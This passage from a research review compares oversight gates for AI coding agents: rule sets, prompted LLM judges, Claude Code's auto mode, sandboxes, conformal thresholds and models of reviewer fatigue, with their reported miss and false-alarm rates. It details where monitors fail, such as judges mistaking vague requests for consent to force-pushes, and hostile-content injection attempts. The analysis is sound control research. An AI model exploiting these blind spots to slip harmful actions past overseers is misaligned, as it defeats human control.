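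*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared 170 rules with DeepSeek-V3, a general model from 2024, on 300 scenarios. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared 847 patterns with GPT-4.1-mini on 216 simulated runs of coding agents. Half of the runs contained a planted violation. *StepShield* calculates its rates per run, so a clean run counts as a false alarm if any step is flagged.

| Test | Gate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
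|---|---|---|---|
| 549 commands | 22 patterns | 83% | 0% |
| | CARE, rules only | 24% | 1.8% |
| | Prompted judge | 33% | 11% |
| | Llama Guard 3 (trained) | 60% | 1.2% |
| | Granite Guardian (trained) | 18% | 46% |
| 300 scenarios | 50 patterns | 88% | 0% |
| | AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| | Prompted judge | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 216 runs | 847 patterns | 14% | 78% |
| | Prompted judge | 4.6% | 5.6% |

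The prompted judge missed less harm than the rules in every pairing except the one with CARE, which beat it on both rates. But CARE had some advantages. Of its 139 patterns, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and 137 of the 220 dangerous commands come from tests that simulate techniques in that catalogue. The judge was also a fairly small open model. The two trained estimators had learned to moderate conversations, not to check shell commands, so their results are weak evidence about estimators trained on agents' actions.

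On Yang's second set of 630 scenarios, the judge missed about 6 of 344 dangerous actions and the rules missed 22. This contradicts Yang's conclusion that the rules beat the judge on every measure. The rules did better only on speed, false alarms (4 of 188 safe actions, against about 6 for the judge) and accuracy, which here means choosing the exact label from "allow", "warn", "block" and "review". About 80 of the judge's 94 errors were mistakes such as choosing "review" instead of "block", which are neither misses nor false alarms. Yang had also added rules after seeing which of the 630 scenarios the earlier version missed.

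A judge's error rates depend heavily on its instructions. When Yang ran the same DeepSeek model through NeMo Guardrails, a framework designed for chatbots, the model caught every dangerous action in the 300 scenarios but also stopped 96% of the harmless actions.

Felicia and colleagues also found that the patterns' first alarm came, on average, five steps before the violation, on a harmless action. If only alarms at the violation or within three steps after it count, the patterns caught 20% of the violating runs and the judge 85%. The paper's conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight goes too far, given that CARE's rules stopped fewer than 2% of ordinary commands. The test may also have favoured the judge, because language models wrote the runs and made the agent's thoughts tidier than they are in real logs.

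### What happened afterwards

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 682 tasks in which the obvious approach causes damage, such as leaking a credential or deleting data, and checked whether the damage occurred. Every gate was tested on the same tasks, but the commands sometimes differed because the agent changes course when a command is blocked.

Without a gate, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate was 15.0% with CARE, including its judge, and 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, a difference of one task. The rate ranged from 16.0% to 18.8% with three models trained as safety guards. These results are weak evidence about auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of an Anthropic model, and the agent attempted each task only once with each gate.

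Wu and colleagues argue that all these gates failed because they read only text. For example, the command `make clean && make` deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents don't appear in the command. To test this, they built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command.

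| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Prompted judge with the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last row is Caper, the researchers' own gate. It runs each command in a container without network access, gives the judge a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the judge objects. Showing the judge these observed effects improved results far more than any choice between rules and models did. Showing it predicted effects, which resemble SafePred's forecasts, prevented even more harm, but the judge then blocked most of the harmless twins.

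These pairs are the hardest possible case for a gate that reads only text, since nothing in the text distinguishes them. Observing what a command does also has limits. If Caper ran the command that deletes last year's backups, its report would show that the folder disappears, which was already clear from the command, but not whether the company keeps another copy.

### How auto mode divides the work

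Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented gate in wide use. It has been the default for new sessions on several plans since 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. As the first section described, fixed rules settle the simplest cases, a fast filter checks most other actions, and a slower check decides on the actions the filter flags.

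Both stages of what Anthropic calls auto mode's classifier use a prompted general language model rather than a trained estimator. At launch, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both stages received the same input except for the final instruction. The instructions contain more than twenty written block rules, a list of exceptions, and a description of which servers and services the user trusts. Much of the learned model's work is therefore applying written rules to particular cases.

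The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile text. In tests, including this material made the judge worse at recognising actions that went beyond the request. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

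Anthropic also tested each stage on simulated data leaks, shown here beside the error rates from the first section.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released 95% of the ordinary actions that the filter had stopped, along with 11% of the overeager ones. It cannot catch anything that the filter let through, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. Misses rose from three or four of the 52 overeager actions to nine. The 6.6% miss rate does not match a whole number of actions, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.

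In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push (a PR is a proposed set of code changes). A more accurate estimate of harm would not fix these misses, because the error concerns consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

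These figures exclude some harm. Edits inside the project folder never reach the judge, so a bad edit to a configuration file there would not count as a miss. The figures also make Anthropic's evidence from Gusto, a payroll company, look weaker. About 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the gate is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would cause blocks in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 checked actions.

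### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's August 2026 study compared auto mode with the paid testers described in the first section. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), and the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Stopping a command if either auto mode or the tester blocked it would therefore have stopped 943. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

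The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that learned estimators catch more harm than written rules, because the study didn't include a rule set. A short deny list might have caught many of the same commands, since Anthropic chose them to be clearly dangerous. The planted commands never ran, so the 89% measures agreement with harm labels. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose.

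Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

These percentages depend on how many sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 4,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 96 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be more harmful despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have given auto mode different work. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

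In another test in the study, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to mislead agents through hostile content, and none succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the gate's effectiveness, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with all permission checks switched off.

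### Willison's case for fixed limits

When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison objected to relying on it, arguing in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protection against planted instructions is non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different answers. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic partly agreed, and its own *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments and warned that auto mode's classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear.

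Willison's example is a command that installs every package on a project's list, which auto mode allows by default. If an attacker has compromised one of those packages, the gate offers no protection. But the judge allows this command because its written instructions make an exception for it, so the example shows a weakness of rules at least as much as of models.

A rule that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. CARE's static rules would miss the same 53 of 220 dangerous commands every time. But developers can find such gaps through testing and close them, which is harder when the answer varies. Willison's stronger argument is that a sandbox does not need to recognise harm. An agent with no network connection cannot send out customer records, however harmless the command looks.

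One reply is that written rules stop little because users make them so broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge.

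That is a good argument against leaving allow rules to busy users, but it does not weaken the case for a sandbox, whose limits hold whichever commands a user has approved. Anthropic objects that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks that need the network or the host machine do not work inside one. Users who find this tiresome may switch the sandbox off, just as they write broad allow rules.

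### Hard denies and the order of checks

Auto mode now combines the judge with hard denies, which no request can override. A user can lift an ordinary block, such as the one on force-pushes, by explicitly asking, but the block on sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard deny. Users who want to send them anyway must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

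No request can override a hard deny, so the judge can't mistake one for permission, which is the most common cause of auto mode's misses. But the judge must still recognise that a command sends data out, and a hard deny doesn't help with that. Users' own deny patterns are stricter, because ordinary code checks them before the judge sees the action.

Most prohibitions are hard to express as built-in controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold written instructions for Claude Code. By a strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching built-in control. The agent may follow the other rules, but no such control enforces them.

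Code can also help the judge by looking up facts. Auto mode now gives the judge the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. In RATION, by contrast, a model writes the constraints and code enforces them.

When a gate contains both rules and a judge, its errors depend on which can overrule the other. Yang had DeepSeek review every action that the rules did not block, and used the more severe verdict. On the 300 scenarios, the miss rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In CARE, the judge reviewed 23 uncertain commands out of 549, released three harmless ones, and caught no additional danger. In StepShield, the rules' high-confidence verdicts were final, and only the remaining cases went to the judge. This combination did far worse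 than the judge alone, missing 24% of violating runs and flagging 44% of clean ones, because the judge could not correct mistakes in the high-confidence verdicts.

Yang's order is safer for actions that could do irreversible damage, because either component can stop them. Auto mode's order suits routine work, where a second check mainly removes false alarms.

### Simple scores for human decisions

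Psychologists compared simple scores with fitted models decades before AI agents existed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined scores that add up a few predictors using weights not fitted to the outcome. For instance, one can predict how well graduate students will do by putting their test scores and earlier grades on a common scale and adding them with equal weights. Such scores predicted better than experts' overall judgments, and Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing predictors but poor at combining them. On new cases, the scores often did about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance.

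In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers built a checklist by selecting a few features, fitting a regression and rounding the weights to small whole numbers. The checklist, based on the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, did better than the judges and about as well as a random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, using all the available features. The result held across 22 other kinds of decision. The researchers had to estimate the outcomes for detained defendants because of the selective labels problem described earlier.

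These studies support simple formulas for combining features, but in both, somebody had already reduced each case to a few informative numbers. With a shell command, most of the work is finding out what it will do. When Liu and colleagues removed the score for the type of operation, CARE's detection rate fell from 76% to 42%. A sensible design might therefore use a model or a test run to determine features, such as whether a deletion is reversible, and a short written formula to combine them. The weights in Jung and colleagues' checklist also came from recorded outcomes, which few organisations have for their agents.

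### Unfamiliar actions, drift, audits and cost

Rules tend to do worse on actions their writers didn't anticipate. Liu and colleagues tested CARE on dangerous commands from three other sources, using the F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A prompted judge scored 84 against CARE's 69 on misuse of ordinary system programs, and 74 against 66 on published exploit code. But the list of 22 patterns scored 82 on the exploit code, because such code often repeats the same destructive commands.

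In another test, a language model wrote 600 attack commands, and the researchers used a sandbox to run the ones that each gate allowed. With CARE's static rules, 37% of the 600 commands passed the gate and succeeded, so the miss rate was at least 37%, compared with 24% on the main test.

A rule set can protect against unfamiliar actions by stopping any action it does not cover. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that works this way. On one benchmark, 13% of the calls the gate stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. A coding agent needs the shell constantly, so this policy would block much of its ordinary work.

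None of these studies followed a gate for long enough to measure drift, the gradual change in agents, tools and users that makes an estimator less accurate. Rules stay the same until somebody edits them, but users keep adding exceptions. The share of Claude Code users with an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A prompted judge can change suddenly if the provider replaces the model behind it, so it needs a new test each time, even if its instructions stay the same. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper a weaker judge but kept the same reports of observed effects, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 33.3%.

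Improvements to a judge need retesting too, because they can make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic gave the judge more information about its environment. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

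For audits, CARE records the scores and patterns behind each decision, and anyone can rerun its static rules and get the same result. Auto mode's second stage gives a reason for each block, but its fast filter outputs only a yes or no, so the actions it lets through, including the harmful ones it misses, have no explanation.

Rules are also much faster and cheaper to run. In Yang's test, they took about 2 milliseconds per action, while the judge took 1.3 seconds, including the connection to a remote server. Over a session of 200 actions, the rules would take less than half a second and the judge more than four minutes. Liu and colleagues ran their judge on their own hardware and it took 46 milliseconds per command, so much of the delay depends on where the model runs. Caper's approvals took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost about two cents per task. The judge accounts for almost all of both.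 Without the report of observed effects, the same judge took 3.3 seconds and cost 1.7 cents.

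## At what estimated harm should a person be asked?

A gate that holds an action for review spends some of a person's time on a chance to prevent a loss. Suppose that an action causes a loss of size L with probability p, that a review costs c, and that the reviewer stops a share d of harmful actions. If the gate lets the action run, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is p(1 − d)L, plus the cost of the review. Asking is therefore cheaper when

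p × L × d > c, or p > c / (L × d)

If a harmful action causes a loss of 10,000, a review costs 5 and the reviewer stops half of all harmful actions, the gate should request a review when the chance of harm exceeds 5/(10,000 × 0.5) = 0.1%. If the reviewer stops 14%, about the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the threshold rises to about 0.36%.

A worse reviewer should be asked less often, because each question prevents less harm at the same cost. Asking less often doesn't have to mean running more actions, because the gate can also block them. Suppose blocking a harmless action loses work worth 50, and the reviewer never rejects a harmless action. With the better reviewer, the gate should ask when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 0.9%, and block anything above that. With the worse one, it should ask only between 0.36% and 0.52%. A reviewer who stopped fewer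 than about 10% of harmful actions would never be worth asking.

The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the possible loss is only 100, the better reviewer is worth asking only when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. A gate that applies one probability threshold to every action will ask too often about minor mistakes or too rarely about serious ones. An estimate of expected harm avoids this problem because it combines p and L. Deleting last year's backups adds 10 expected hours of work, so a reviewer who stops 14% of harmful actions saves 1.4 hours on average, which easily justifies a five-minute review. Deleting only January's backups adds 50 expected minutes, so the same review would save 7 minutes on average.

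### Wrong scores with the right ranking

The rule compares a score with an amount of money or time, so the scores must be calibrated as well as correctly ranked. Here is an invented month of 10,000 actions, with the better reviewer and a threshold of 0.1%.

| True chance of harm | Actions | Correct scores | Scores five times too high | Scores ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 9,000 | Run | Ask | Run |
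| 0.5% | 900 | Ask | Ask | Run |
| 5% | 100 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Prevented loss minus cost of reviews | | 42,500 | 11,000 | 24,500 |

All three estimators rank the actions identically, but scores that are too high lead to 9,000 needless reviews of actions that hardly ever do harm, and scores that are too low leave 900 actions worth checking unreviewed.

Ordinary training methods can cause much larger errors than these. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) trained an estimator on a mix in which about half the actions were harmful, and counted each harmful example three times. If only 1% of actions in real use are harmful, a model that fitted this mix perfectly would overstate the odds of harm by a factor of 297, and an action with a 0.1% chance of harm would get a score of about 0.23.

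### A threshold from held-out data

CORA, the gate that Feng and colleagues built around this estimator, doesn't need calibrated scores. It checks the actions of agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The trained estimator, called the Guardian, scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. An action runs if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it goes to a second model, the Diagnostician, which can abort the action, tell the agent to reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

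The threshold comes from n labelled actions that the developers kept out of training. CORA uses the largest τ that satisfies

(1 + Σ ℓᵢ × 1[sᵢ ≤ τ]) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if action i has a harmful label and 0 if not, the bracket is 1 if the action's score is at or below τ and 0 if not, and α is the limit the user chooses. The sum counts the harmful actions the gate would have let through. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. With 1,075 labelled actions and a limit of 5%, the gate may let through at most 52 harmful ones. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled actions, even if the gate stops every harmful one.

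The gate guarantees that the next action will be both harmful and executed with probability at most α, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This requires the next action to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any ordering of the n + 1 actions would have been equally likely. The next action is then no more likely than any of the others to be a harmful one that gets through. The guarantee doesn't require accurate scores, but poor scores make the gate hold more harmless actions.

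The formula behind this guarantee counts harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposed actions, although Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit keeps them to at most 1% of autonomous actions on average. If a gate ran 100 of 1,000 proposed actions and 10 of those 100 were harmful, it would meet the limit even though 10% of the actions it ran were harmful. When harmful actions are rare, the limit may not require asking a person about any action. If 10 in 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, a gate that runs everything meets a 1% limit.

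The limit also doesn't account for the size of the harm. If each harmful action causes a loss of 10,000, a 5% limit would allow an average loss of up to 500 per proposed action, a hundred times the cost of the review in the earlier example.

The guarantee covers labelled harm at each step. Feng and colleagues had labellers judge each step from the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, and did not allow them to use anything that happened later. Deleting the backups would count as harm only if a labeller recognised the danger from that information.

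The guarantee also covers only data like the calibration data. New apps or a redesigned screen can break exchangeability, and steps within one run depend on each other. The researchers keep whole runs together when they split the data, and propose giving more weight to calibration actions from apps that are common in real use. They do not claim that this weighting restores the full guarantee.

CORA was tested on 1,075 held-out actions, with a limit of 5% on the share of all actions that were harmful and ran. It let 90% of actions run, and the harmful share was 2.4%. In a second test with the same threshold, 93.3% ran and the harmful share was 5.7%, which is over the limit. The second test apparently also counted actions that the Diagnostician released after the Guardian had held them. If both tests used the same actions, the Diagnostician released 36, of which 35 were harmful. The guarantee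 covers only the Guardian's threshold, so a careless reviewer, human or not, can push the harmful share over the limit by releasing held actions.

Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 phone tasks with built-in dangers. With CORA, 4.4% of steps were harmful and executed, compared with 3.6% for the same agent without a gate. The share of all steps that were executed was 80% with CORA and 44% without a gate. The paper calls this share the "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved anything. Among executed steps, the reported harm rate was 5.3% with CORA and 6.4% without a gate. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, CORA missed 24% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 54% of safe ones. These results are measured against harm labels and don't show that CORA makes the agent safer overall.

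### Acting on the worst plausible case

CORA's limit holds on average over many actions, so it offers little protection if one unusual action could ruin a company. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more cautious approach. When several hypotheses about the world remain plausible, the gate uses an upper bound on the chance of harm across them.

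Suppose a gate assigns a starting probability to each of three hypotheses about last year's backups, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, such as a log entry that mentions a second copy.

| Hypothesis | Probability at the start | Probability now | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy exists | 50% | 90% | 0.01% |
| No other copy, healthy database | 40% | 9.8% | 2% |
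| No other copy, failing database | 10% | 0.2% | 40% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the current probabilities, is 0.29%, so a gate with a threshold of 0.36% would let the deletion run. A cautious gate keeps every hypothesis whose current probability is at least δ times its starting probability, and uses the highest chance of harm among those as its bound. With δ = 5%, it drops the third hypothesis, because the current probability of 0.2% is less than 5% of the starting 10%. The bound is then 2%, and the gate holds the deletion. With δ = 1%, the third hypothesis stays and the bound is 40%.

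A short proof explains the choice of cut-off. If a hypothesis is true, the expected value of 1 divided by its probability never rises as evidence arrives. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always stays on the list, and the bound is never below the true chance of harm. The proof does not require independent observations, which is useful because an agent's steps are not independent.

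The proof holds only if one hypothesis on the list is exactly true and has a starting probability above zero, and the gate calculates the updates exactly. If every hypothesis on the list assumed that another copy exists, the bound would be 0.01%, however dangerous the deletion was. A realistic list for a server would be far too long for exact calculation, so a working gate would have to approximate the updates, which the proof does not cover.

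This caution causes false alarms. In the example, another copy exists 90% of the time, so most of these holds prevent no harm. The bound is seven times the average chance of harm with δ = 5% and 140 times with δ = 1%. A far-fetched hypothesis stays on the list until evidence reduces its probability enough, or forever if no evidence bears on it. A gate that used the bound for every action would probably hold most unfamiliar work. The method is better suited to a few actions where one miss would be worse than hundreds of unnecessary reviews.

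### Reviewers who disagree and get tired

So far, the assumptions have been that an action's harmfulness doesn't depend on who judges it and that the reviewer is equally reliable all day. Turan (2026) examines both assumptions for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan collected 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Written rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and Claude Haiku, a small general model, scored the rest. Turan also chose a penalty for each combination of label and decision.

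| Turan's label | Cost if the gate runs the action | Cost if the gate asks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, the lowest-cost policy was to ask about almost everything. The gate could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. Turan concludes that the gate cannot safely decide alone on such difficult inputs, but the result depends heavily on the costs and the choice of actions. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, asking has a lower expected cost than running it once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so asking about every test action costs 0.58 per action, while running every one costs 14.5.

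The gate ranked the actions better than this conclusion suggests. Turan measured the share of dangerous actions among those the gate would run. Averaged over all thresholds, this share was 0.374. On this set, a random ranking would score about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30. A larger model, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.351.

Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same actions in each role. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. An estimator fitted to the cautious reviewer's labels would therefore be trained to treat 64% of these actions as dangerous, compared with 30% for one fitted to the pragmatic reviewer's labels. The choice of reviewer can change the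 gate's decisions as much as a change of threshold would.

The figure of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much people would disagree, because the three reviewers were told to take different attitudes to risk. Their majority verdict matched Turan's label in 74% of cases.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

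The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first C reviews. The catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation applied these rates to the 125 scored actions and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the gate ran them without review or because the reviewer missed them.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when always asking |
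|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action was worse than asking about roughly two thirds of them, whatever the reviewer's capacity. Turan measured the gate's scores and the agreement among the simulated reviewers, but assumed the costs, the capacity and the shape of the fatigue curve. The labels are one person's judgment. The simulation shows that more questions can reduce safety if reviewers tire as assumed, and Turan says that it is not a finding about real people.

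Real reviewers seem to become less careful, but they may start with a much lower catch rate, as Anthropic's testers did. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which would raise the threshold for asking from 0.3% to 1%, given a loss of 10,000 and a review cost of 5.

Each question also tires the reviewer, which makes later reviews less reliable. Suppose that one extra question reduces the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points in each of the next 40 reviews, and that 1% of those actions are harmful, with a loss of 10,000 each. The expected loss from the reduced reliability is 40 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 80. Adding the 5 for the reviewer's time brings the total to 85. For a reviewer who otherwise stops half of harmful actions, the threshold for asking rises from a 0.1% to a 1.7% probability of harm. The gate should therefore trigger a question only when the probability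 of harm is well above the level that would justify a single review on its own.

### Policies that learn when to ask

Developers can train a policy to decide when to ask a person instead of calculating a threshold. When a model chooses which cases to pass to a person, researchers call this learning to defer. Most of these methods assume that the person's reliability is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) introduces FALCON, which, according to Turan, replaces this assumption with fatigue curves based on psychology. An earlier method, DeCCaF, assumes each expert's error rate is fixed but limits how many cases each expert can receive.

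A limit on the number of cases raises the threshold for asking. If 200 actions a day are worth asking about and the reviewer can handle 50, the gate should send the 50 for which p × L × d is largest. If reviewing the last of these saves 40 on average, the threshold is about 40, even if the reviewer's time costs only 5. To account for fatigue too, a developer needs to know how quickly reviewers tire. In June 2026, Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. The results from Anthropic's testers, published two months later, provide two rough points on such a curve.

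Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, train the agent to ask and the overseer to respond. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and at the same time the overseer either trusts the agent or steps in. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer steps in. In the main version, both receive the same reward:

R = −λ × 1[unsafe action] − c₁ × 1[agent asks] − c₂ × 1[overseer steps in]

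Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose. This is true by definition when their rewards are identical. They extend the result to some games in which the rewards differ, as long as being asked more often does not separately benefit the human. Unlike a gate, this arrangement depends on the agent's willingness to ask, because the overseer cannot stop an agent that acts alone.

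The first test of the method used a gridworld where an agent had learned a route before lava appeared on it. The overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent no longer entered the lava, and the two players intervened in about 28% of steps.

The main test used 144 tasks with tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each task into a small diagram of steps and assigned a probability and a loss to each risk. In one task, a user asks an agent to give party guests access to a smart lock. If the agent acts alone on the guest list, it has an 80% chance of making a mistake with a loss of 40, so the expected loss is 32. Asking and stepping in have a combined loss of 6.

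Two copies of a language model, one playing the agent and one the human, were trained on 114 tasks and tested on the other 30. On average, the agent asked at 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones. Before training, it asked at about 85% of risky steps and between 40% and 50% of safe ones, so a large part of what it learned was not to ask at safe steps.

This was an easy version of the problem. Safe steps carried no risk, while the expected losses at the smart lock's two risky steps were at least five times the cost of asking. The overseer also never failed to prevent a violation. If it stopped only 14% of the mistakes, asking about the guest list would reduce the expected loss by 0.14 × 32 ≈ 4.5. Asking costs 6, so the agent would do better not to ask. A model supplied the probabilities and costs, so the test doesn't measure human review or real harm.

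The reliability of the training is also uncertain, because Overman and Bayati report results for "all 10 successful training runs" without saying how many runs failed. In all ten, the agent learned to ask at 98% or more of risky steps, but if another ten runs had failed, a developer could expect only half of training runs to succeed.

A policy can also take recent mistakes into account. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose errors come in clusters, because a false belief or a bad edit can lead to further errors. Each incident raises the expected rate of new ones, and the effect then fades. In 78 held-out coding-agent sessions containing 52 incidents, this model predicted the timing and type of incidents better than one that ignored earlier incidents. The improvement was equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in predicted probability per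 incident (90% interval 1.1 to 1.6). The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the incident labels are provisional.

They then trained a policy to decide when a person should take over, how carefully to check the work, and when to hand control back. In simulations, the policy did better than leaving either the person or the AI in control throughout, but the simulations assumed that checking reduces the spread of errors. This suggests that a gate could raise its estimate of p after an error, so that it checks with a person about actions it would otherwise let through, and lower the estimate again if no further errors follow.
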